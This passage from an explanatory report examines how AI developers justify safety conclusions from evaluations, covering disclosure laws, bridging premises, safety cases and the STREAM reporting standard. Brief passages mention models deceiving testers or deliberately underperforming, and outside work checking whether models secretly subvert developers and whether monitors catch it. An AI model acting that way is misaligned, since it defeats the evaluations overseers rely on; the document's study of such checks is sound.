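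IBM scored 95, the highest in the index. This shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, but not that IBM's safety conclusions follow from its evidence. The index awards points for information about training data, computing power, use after release and other matters, much of which has no bearing on a given safety claim. Some of it is relevant, such as how far a developer's training data overlaps with its test questions. If the overlap is large, a model may score well on a safety test because it has already seen the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues draw on the index to report that no major developer adequately discloses this overlap.

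### What the law requires companies to publish

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to link evidence to conclusions, though mostly in documents that only the regulator sees. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as Vishwarupe and colleagues note, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to a decision rule.

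METR (2025) has published a template for such a framework, with sections on how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable and what its model reports contain. However, the public may not see the justification, because the Code calls for companies to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

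California's SB 53 puts more emphasis on public documents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law does not expressly require them to explain why the results justify the release. A company could apparently comply by publishing an accurate summary that never says what result would have changed its decision to release the model.

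SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they generally have to describe and justify the redactions, and they must keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. A published framework gives outsiders a standard to apply, but it need not contain the reasoning for a particular model.

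Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028, but how much they help will depend on what auditors have to check. A company with vague thresholds could easily pass an audit that checks only whether it followed its own framework. If auditors also judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions, they could supply the link between the two that the public documents lack.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies three weaknesses in rules on disclosing training data that are also useful for thinking about safety disclosures. The required information may not serve the rule's purpose, regulators may not enforce the rule, and the disclosures may change neither what developers do nor what the public understands. The missing link between evidence and conclusion is an example of the first weakness. Strict enforcement would not fix it, because a company can comply fully without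 providing the link.

### What publication makes possible

Still, outsiders could not have made most of the criticisms above if the companies had published nothing. A document can contain evidence against its own conclusion even when it fails to establish that conclusion. Simula's researchers found the sevenfold increase in Anthropic's own card, and cheema's objection starts from a figure that Anthropic chose to release.

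Publication also creates a record that people can return to. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Because both ratings are public, readers can see the change and ask whether the earlier rating was too confident.

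Readers can also compare one document with another. thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. His main evidence is METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate refers to a different internal model, which makes the comparison imperfect, though he considers the two models reasonably close in capability. The estimate still gives readers a figure from outside the company to compare with Anthropic's decision.

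Companies may also have to answer in court for what they publish. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), a law firm note, points out that the disclosures required by AI laws now exist alongside the same companies' investor presentations, financial filings and advertising. If the two sets of statements diverge, a company could be liable under the AI laws and also under securities, fraud or consumer protection law. Cooley regards the theory of liability as old, but says the new disclosures create a larger and more detailed record than before.

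This threat should discourage plain falsehoods, but it may do less to make claims checkable, because a precise claim is easier to prove false than a vague one. A company that writes "at least 95% on test T" takes a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "reliably". Unless the law also requires precision, lawyers may well advise their clients to choose the vaguer wording.

### Why transparency is not enough

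Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't make people's trust in the most advanced AI systems match how trustworthy those systems are. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and readers need expertise to interpret the rest. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given the record of self-checking in other industries. They say public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

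The researchers expect the problem to grow. A company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where the public can't test them, or publish less about its safeguards so that criminals can't learn to defeat them. More complex systems will be harder to understand from their answers alone, and more capable ones may deceive testers or deliberately do badly on tests. The researchers therefore propose independent auditors with secure access to confidential information, and a scale of assurance levels to show how much an auditor relied on what the company told them.

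Vishwarupe and colleagues support their case with the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which they chose because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure to date. According to them, the public had a technical report, an updated risk assessment and evaluations by two outside organisations. But key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted, much of the testing relied on Anthropic's internal methods, and outsiders still could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

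Secrecy explains only some of the failures. Anthropic could probably have said which biological results would have triggered its threshold without helping anyone to build a weapon, and a developer reveals little by stating the temperature used in a benchmark run. Brundage and colleagues say that companies could and should publish more than they do. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a professional interest in outside review. The paper's argument is strongest where the evidence behind a claim is dangerous or confidential. In other cases, a developer could often make its claim checkable by adding a few sentences to the system card.

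## The step from test result to safety conclusion

Often the most useful sentence to add to a system card is one that states the bridging premise, the further assumption needed to get from a test score to a safety conclusion. An example is "a model that scores below 50% on these virology questions cannot help anyone make a biological weapon". The premise is usually easier to dispute than the score because it is a prediction about what people could do with the model rather than a measurement.

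### Finding the premise

A reassuring conclusion usually relies on a premise of the form "a model that fails this test cannot cause this harm". This is equivalent to "any model that could cause this harm would pass this test", which is easier to examine because a reader can look for ways a dangerous model might fail. For example, the testers may have allowed too few attempts, the test may require a skill that a real attacker would supply, or the model may have failed on purpose.

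Few of these premises always hold, so it matters how often a dangerous model would fail the test. Suppose a reader gives a model a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, and 90% of harmless models would fail it. If 10% of dangerous models would also fail, a failure lowers the chance of danger to about 3%. If half of them would fail, the same published result lowers it only to about 12%.

If a model does well on a test of weapons knowledge and its developer still judges it safe, the developer needs a different premise. It might be that a lack of laboratory skill, rather than of knowledge, stops people from building a weapon. That may well be true, but then the knowledge test no longer supports the safety conclusion, and the reader should look for evidence about laboratory skill.

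To find the bridging premise that connects test results to a safety verdict, a reader can list the results offered for the verdict and try to describe a situation in which they are all accurate but the verdict is false. The premise is whatever rules that situation out. It may be stated in the system card, the framework's definition of the threshold, or the company's account of the threat. If it isn't in any of them, the reader can write the weakest premise that would make the verdict follow from the results, though the company may have relied on a different one.

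*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) applies a set of questions to safety documents that also help in checking the step from test result to safety conclusion. Two of them are what the developer compared the result with and whether safeguards were on during the test. A score of 60%, for example, is above the human expert average if that average is 40%, but well below it if the average is 90%.

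### Unexplained conclusions in 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, checked the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 models for an explanation of why the test results indicated safety. He found that the companies mostly didn't give one. Newer models have since replaced these, but the reports are still useful examples of a safety conclusion with a missing premise.

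OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have crossed its High threshold. It reported four biology tests for o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly too easy to be informative, and on the other three it matched or substantially outperformed human experts. If anything, these results suggest dangerous capabilities rather than rule them out. OpenAI did not explain why it placed o3 just below the threshold or what result would have put it above.

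Google DeepMind's stated reason for its safety conclusion was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help people through the key bottlenecks. It published results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it were stronger.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusions. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 is safe, because both models could have been above the danger level. Published thresholds also need to be defensible, and Stein-Perlman considered at least two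 of Anthropic's absurd.

The cybersecurity results had similar gaps. OpenAI concluded that its models did not succeed "sufficiently" at professional-level hacking challenges, but it didn't say what success rate would be sufficient, and one of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them. DeepMind didn't state its thresholds either, but this matters less because its models' scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible.

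Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation, a separate problem, made the models look less capable than they were. He did not show that any of the verdicts was wrong, and the companies may have had good reasons that they did not publish. He asked only that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy.

### Decision rules in 2026

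Some 2026 system cards include the premise that connects the test result to the safety conclusion. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The premise is that Mythos 5 is below the threshold and that a model that does worse on every test must be below it too. If Sonnet 5 had done better on even one test, this argument would have failed and Anthropic would have needed another, though its verdict might still have been right.

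When a safety claim rests on comparing a new model with an older one, any doubt about the older model carries over. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as below CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and judged that the model's risk in this area did not exceed that of Mythos 5. But in the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had described its CB-2 judgement as much less clear than for previous models. If the Opus 5 judgement depends on this comparison, it is at least as uncertain as the Mythos 5 judgement.

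The biological assessment of Mythos 5.2, by contrast, does not specify the trigger for CB-2. So companies have not solved the problem Stein-Perlman described, and the same company can state its reasoning in one card and omit it in another.

The companies' policies partly explain why. As Samadi notes, Anthropic concedes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it can't yet specify in advance exactly which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument instead. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, test results inform the decision, which also reflects a "holistic" judgement of all the evidence and of how robust the methods were. Models outgrow tests, so a pass mark written into a policy could be useless two years later. But a company has chosen its tests by the time it writes a system card, and it could set the rule just before running them.

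A precise threshold does not remove the need for such a rule. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out two conditions, either of which puts a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets.

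A convincing demonstration of either condition would establish that a model is at Critical, apart from some argument over words like "many". But the conditions don't specify which test results would show that a model is below Critical. In August 2026, after considering test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" capabilities at this level. That wording puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. A company could describe the same results as "we found no conclusive evidence of Critical capabilities", so a complete decision rule has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

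### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers have notations that show each premise of an argument. One of them, claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), has three basic elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or another document. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. The bridging premise belongs in the argument.

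People who use CAE notation can still leave out the argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss a published CAE diagram for AI that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. They consider this a basic mistake.

A reader can put a published claim into this form in five steps:

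1. Write down the top claim, including the model version and the threshold.
2. Divide it into sub-claims that would establish it together, and explain why they would be enough.
3. Attach the published evidence to the sub-claims, and explain why each item bears on its sub-claim.
4. Mark as an assumption anything that the argument needs but nobody has supported.
5. For each link, list the defeaters, which are facts that would break it. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, while others show only that the evidence fails to support it.

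For example, the top claim in Anthropic's argument about Mythos 5.2 is that the model has not reached CB-2, meaning that it can't replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon. The sub-claims below are a reconstruction, and another reader might divide the argument differently.

| Sub-claim | Published support | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The two research scenarios require the same abilities as weapons work | None in the results, so this is an assumption | Models that do badly in the scenarios do well at weapons work |
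| Participants drew out the model's full ability | 16 participants worked on each scenario, but teams reported serious operational problems | The same teams score much higher with better tools |
| Work done with the model falls short of expert work | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Experts without the model also score about 3 |
| A shortfall of this size means that the model can't replace experts | None stated; this is the bridging premise | A well-funded team can repair a weak plan by trial and error |

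The first and last sub-claims in this argument are unsupported. The graders' published time estimates also count against the top claim, because they suggest that Mythos 5.2 saves more expert labour than Opus 5.5 did. Anthropic may have had a good reason for giving more weight to the feasibility scores than to these estimates, but the argument needs to include that reason.

The diagram also shows how much depends on tests with human participants. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion about the previous model, Mythos 5.1, pointed this out. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of was a task in designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Readers who doubt the human studies may find few recent automated results to rely on instead.

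### Safety cases

A safety case extends this kind of argument to a whole system. Feakins and colleagues use a definition from safety engineering, in which a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries adopted them later, including carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building management. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024.

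Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Work on AI has concentrated on the decision to release a finished model, where the argument tends to be that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout the design that reduced the chance of harm. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the argument. For an AI model, the equivalent would include evidence about how the developer chose the training methods and whether it changed them to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

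This is a strong criticism of a threshold claim that relies on a few tests, but it is less clear how far AI developers could follow the example of aircraft makers. An engineer can often explain why a part will hold under a given load. AI developers can't yet explain much of what their models do, so they may have to rely more on testing than aircraft makers would accept.

OpenAI has since proposed starting earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards.) Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI described as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level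 of AI capability brings its own complexity.

The Chinese business journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the guidelines, the safety case should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. The training run should stop automatically if staff don't respond in time to a priority safety alert. By November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

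In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that the full list would be far better than current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The public may also gain less than OpenAI's reviewers. According to 卜, the guidelines let internal oversight bodies see the safety case and give auditors enough access to verify it, while the commitment to publish covers investigations of serious incidents. Outsiders would still have to judge OpenAI's conclusion without seeing the argument.

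### Arguments written to reach a conclusion

A structured argument can still be dishonest. A developer that wants to continue a training run can include only the sub-claims it can support and cite only favourable evidence for them. Each step might be reasonable even though the selection is not. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision someone has already made.

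The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to safety cases on similar grounds. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. This answers part of the objection, since developers can both argue for safety and collect evidence. The incentive remains, however, because the developer still decides what to look for. Evidence without an argument is also inadequate. The 2025 reports contained plenty of results, but readers could not tell what followed from them.

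A diagram can also make a weak premise look as solid as the others. Suppose a top claim depends on five independent sub-claims, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one of them is only 50% likely to be true, the chance can't exceed 50%, however much evidence the developer collects for the other four. The Mythos 5.2 argument has this weakness if the research scenarios are poor stand-ins for weapons work, and adding more participants would not fix it.

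The sub-claim that a list of risks is complete deserves particular suspicion, because nobody can give evidence about a risk that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a claim of this kind about its own list of threats. thezvi has the same worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which depend on the company listing the remaining risks.

### Making the argument harder to bend

One remedy is for developers to publish the defeaters with the argument and report whether they have looked for them. If Anthropic had named "experts without the model also score about 3" as a defeater, readers would have known to ask for the experts' scores. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports them, OpenAI should immediately begin its plan for pausing all affected training runs if someone discovers a new defeater, such as a security flaw that may invalidate the safety case. A developer can still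 leave out the most damaging defeater, so someone else has to look for it too.

Under the guidelines, another member of the team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and estimating the risk separately. The people running the training have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI, which limits their independence. thezvi would ideally extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that it doesn't belong to a single level of management.

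Other industries have a mixed record with a related idea, the risk case, which argues that a system is unsafe. One influential AI paper recommended reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This objection doesn't directly apply to dissent reports, which attack a particular argument and don't have to build a separate one. The long history of safety cases shows that engineers and regulators can work with them, but not that they prevent accidents.

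Outsiders can challenge individual sub-claims. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
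- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on each other. If monitors could miss the reasoning behind an attempt, a lack of recorded attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence. Apollo could therefore weaken the third claim by disproving the fourth, without finding any subversion. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, another of the organisations, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. That could expose defeaters that OpenAI hasn't considered.

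Fixing the decision rule in advance restricts a developer's conclusions most directly. OpenAI did this in 2024 when it tested how persuasive GPT-4o was. Samadi reports that, under thresholds registered beforehand, the model's voice was low risk, while its text "marginally" crossed into medium risk. OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion. Without the thresholds, it could easily have described the same mixed results as low risk overall. Samadi adds that people are likely to repeat the word "Medium" more widely than the qualification, so readers still need the results behind the label.

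A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one, as Stein-Perlman's complaint about absurd thresholds shows. Readers therefore still have to examine the bridging premise by asking why the developer chose that number. Even so, a bad rule is easier to criticise than an unstated one. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past agreed capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

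## What a report must say about how a test was run

A developer can set a sensible threshold in advance and still reach the wrong conclusion, because a score depends on how the testers ran the test. Easier questions, a stricter grader or a second attempt can move a score across the threshold, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell this happened.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should publish about a test so that outsiders can judge it. Version 1 of the standard has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) about chemical and biological capabilities, though many of the criteria would also suit tests in other areas. The researchers consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. Each criterion has minimum requirements and further ones. For each criterion, a report gets one point if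 it meets all the minimum requirements and most of the others, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and otherwise nothing.

STREAM grades the report of a test rather than the test itself. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet every criterion even if its tests and risk judgement were badly flawed, as long as it gave outsiders enough information to find the flaws. A high score therefore isn't evidence that a model is safe, nor does a low score show that the developer tested it badly. But each kind of missing information can lead readers to make a particular mistake.

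### Relevance to a threat

For each test, the developer should name the capability it measures and the threat it relates to, including who the attacker is and how a model could help them. Otherwise, a reader may take a low score as reassurance about a danger the test never measured.

The developer should also state which scores, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. The same test may not be able to do both. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices average 60% on a fairly easy test. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, so harder tests are needed. A reader who did not know this might treat 65% as proof of danger. Treating failure on a very hard test as proof of safety is a worse mistake, because a model can fail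 such a test and still be able to help an attacker.

Finally, a report must include a sample question with an answer, redacted if necessary, and a note on whether it is typical. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. The same score would be much more worrying if the questions required planning.

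### Construction and grading

Nine criteria concern the test itself: how many questions it has, what form the answers take, who wrote and checked the answer key, and who or what graded the answers. Without these details, readers can mistake a feature of the test for a feature of the model. A grader who rejects correct answers in unexpected units makes the model look weaker than it is, and multiple-choice options can contain clues that make it look stronger. Automated graders may give higher scores to models from their own family. Human reviewers in the study by Moshood and colleagues found that automated graders can also be plainly wrong.

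The format alone can change what a comparison seems to show. OpenAI's report on o3 gave results on a virology test from SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates AI models for biological risks. OpenAI used a form of the test in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio recommends a harder form, in which the model has to identify every right answer, and later tested both models that way. Reed and colleagues compare the results:

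| Model | One right answer (OpenAI) | Every right answer (SecureBio) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would conclude that o3 was no better at this than the older o1. That would be a serious mistake if the developer argued that a new model was safe because it was no more capable than the last one.

A random guess is less likely to be right on the harder form. With five options and a single right answer, it succeeds 20% of the time. If any combination of one or more options could be right, there are 31 possible answers, and a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

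Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. A ceiling of 59% seems low, although ambiguous questions and mistakes in an answer key can keep scores well below 100%. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change. Even so, the equal scores were poor evidence that the models were equally capable.

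SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI did disclose which format it had used, but it did not say how that choice might affect the result. In the same report, it clearly explained the possible effect of the format for another test, which it had changed from multiple choice to open questions.

### Version, safeguards and elicitation

A developer should say exactly which version of the model it tested and how that version differs from the one it released. Testers often work on an earlier version, which may be less capable. If the report doesn't mention this, readers will apply the earlier version's results to the released model.

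Readers also need to know which safeguards were on during the test. A model that refuses dangerous questions gets a low score on them even if it could answer them. That score is evidence about the safeguards, and anyone who gets past them may find the model much more capable. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. Removing them may not raise the score, because the extra training that stops a model from refusing can also make it less capable.

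The remaining criterion in this group covers elicitation. The developer should list the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the limits on time and length, and any scaffolding (software around the model that helps it plan, use tools and correct itself). Without this list, a reader may wrongly conclude that a model can't do something because the testers didn't get it to.

The number of attempts a model gets at each task can greatly change its score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, based on one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

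How many attempts a test should allow depends on how easily someone could check the answers. Several attempts help someone who can recognise a good answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works. They help much less if checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it. The developer therefore needs to say how many attempts it allowed and why that number fits the threat.

Different testers can also get very different results from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, a difference ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models. A reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would have badly underestimated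 both models.

In another case, researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model did not have dangerous capabilities, but the low scores were not good evidence for that. Stein-Perlman bases his complaint about weak elicitation on cases like these. They show how far a score can move, but he picked them to make his point, so the usual change may be much smaller.

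Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration. In their illustration, a test falls short in nine respects, each of which preserves 90% of the model's ability, so the result reflects only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of that ability. They acknowledge that this treats the nine as independent, while in practice a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another.

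Academic papers often have the same gaps. Among the full-text papers Gringras and Salahshoor audited, only 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, and only 18.4% of all papers gave the date of the test. Reporting on agents is worse. In Reuel and colleagues' public database, every agent benchmark result lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

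### Performance

An average score can hide rare dangerous answers. McCaslin and colleagues therefore expect that developers will usually need to report the average, the best result, the number of runs, and a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval. In one of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. If the threshold were 60%, publishing only the average would make the model appear comfortably below it.

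The developer should also say whether it tried other test conditions and, if so, publish those results. In the same example, better scaffolding raises the average to 52.6%. Adding more time and taking the best of five answers raises the score to 63.7%. A developer that had run all three versions could publish only the one that suited its conclusion, and readers would wrongly assume it was typical.

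### Baselines

A baseline is a score from people or other models to compare a result with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on multiple-choice tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the scores had improved somewhat but not whether they were good.

Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The results had looked like a modest improvement, but now looked like performance at or above expert level. DeepMind could no longer have relied on the model knowing less than an expert. The scores don't prove that the model was dangerous, though, since skill at multiple-choice questions may not carry over to an attack.

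On the virology test, the experts took a harder form than the model did. They would probably have scored higher on the model's form, so the comparison makes the model look stronger relative to them than it was.

Human scores therefore need as much explanation as a model's. A developer should say who the participants were, how it recruited them, how long they had, which tools they could use and what motivated them to do well. Bored or poorly chosen "experts" would set a low baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Under STREAM, these details count only if they appear in the model report itself. This is strict when the test's creators have already published the human scores, but it spares readers from reassembling the evidence, and copying a few figures takes the developer little effort.

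When a human baseline is impractical or uninformative, for example because older models already far outperform experts, the developer should explain its absence and offer another comparison. Comparing a model with a more capable one can work, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each new model only has to be no worse than some other model the developer accepted, the accepted level of danger can keep rising without anyone having judged it directly. Anthropic's comparisons of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5 are open to this problem.

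### Interpretation

The final group covers the step from results to verdict. The developer should say how much each test contributed to the conclusion and what evidence would have changed it. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical rule under which a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five listed conditions. Without an explanation like this, readers may assume that a long list of results determined the verdict when the developer relied on only one or two of them, or on a general impression.

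The developer should also forecast how much better the model might perform after release. Users often find ways to get more out of a model than the developer's testers did, so a model that tests just below a threshold may later cross it. Without a forecast, readers may assume that a verdict that was correct on release day is permanent.

A report must also state how long the people who judged the results had to consider them before release, and whether they disagreed. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a confident paragraph followed two weeks of discussion or one afternoon, or whether "we" includes several team members who wanted a higher risk rating. These details can't show that a verdict is wrong, but they help readers decide how closely to examine it.

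### Three reports from 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then settled disagreements by consensus or, occasionally, by majority vote, and invited the companies to object. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report because time was short, though all three researchers discussed it. The analysts had all helped write STREAM, so the study can't show whether people with no stake in the standard would reach the same grades.

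They counted 23 criteria. The number is lower than 28 presumably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. For each criterion, they took the best reporting of any test in any of the reports:

| Best reporting found | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Fully met | 8 |
| Partly met | 8 |
| Not met by any report | 7 |

These totals make the companies' reporting look better than it was, because they combine the best parts of three documents. No test description in the Opus 4 report even partly met more than 11 of its 23 applicable criteria, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. Reporting also varied within one document. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another.

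Some gaps would be easy to close, because another company had already reported the missing information. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of them would have had to reveal a secret to add what was missing.

The criteria that no report met include giving a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the evidence that would have overturned the conclusion, all of which matter a great deal to an outside reader. Security may explain some of these omissions. A detailed account of elicitation could help attackers, for example, so STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if an independent party sees them and publicly vouches for them. Security is a weaker excuse for not saying what would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI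 already set "indicative thresholds" internally, so it could have published those.

These reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues excluded companies that had published too little to assess, so their findings describe some of the better reporting of spring 2025 and can't be extended to the whole industry or to current system cards. A reader can still apply the 28 questions to a new card. A list of the unmet criteria is more useful than the total score, because STREAM gives the same weight to stating how many questions a test had as to stating what evidence would have reversed the verdict.

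Companies may not fill in such a checklist. Reuel and colleagues say evaluators have not widely adopted forms they must complete by hand. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template to reduce the work, and *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for concise summaries. A summary is easier to write and read, but it can easily omit details needed to judge whether a score means anything, such as the number of attempts.

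### Tests with human participants

A more serious limitation for readers of 2026 documents is that version 1 of STREAM covers benchmarks but not studies of people working with a model, which companies now also rely on heavily. In a human uplift study, participants attempt a difficult task with and without AI, and the difference shows how much the model helped. Anthropic's biological assessment of Mythos 5.2 lacked this comparison because nobody did the work without the model.

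McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on such studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Developers should explain how they chose and designed the task, why they measured success as they did, and whether they consulted experts. They should also disclose the study's main limits. A study that lasts a few days may miss what a novice could learn from a model over several months. A harmless stand-in task may be easier or harder than the real one. Developers also can't recruit terrorists, so they have to assume that their participants resemble the people they are worried about.

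Without these details, a reader could take a small benefit in one short study to mean that the model would be of little help to anyone.

### The people who ran the test

Two teams could follow the same procedure and deserve different amounts of trust, because one knows the subject better or has less to gain from the result. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that reports also describe the evaluators. Their main questions are:

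- **Expertise and background.** What do the evaluators know about the subject, and what is their record? Someone without the relevant knowledge may accept a plausible but useless answer, or fail to recognise a dangerous one.
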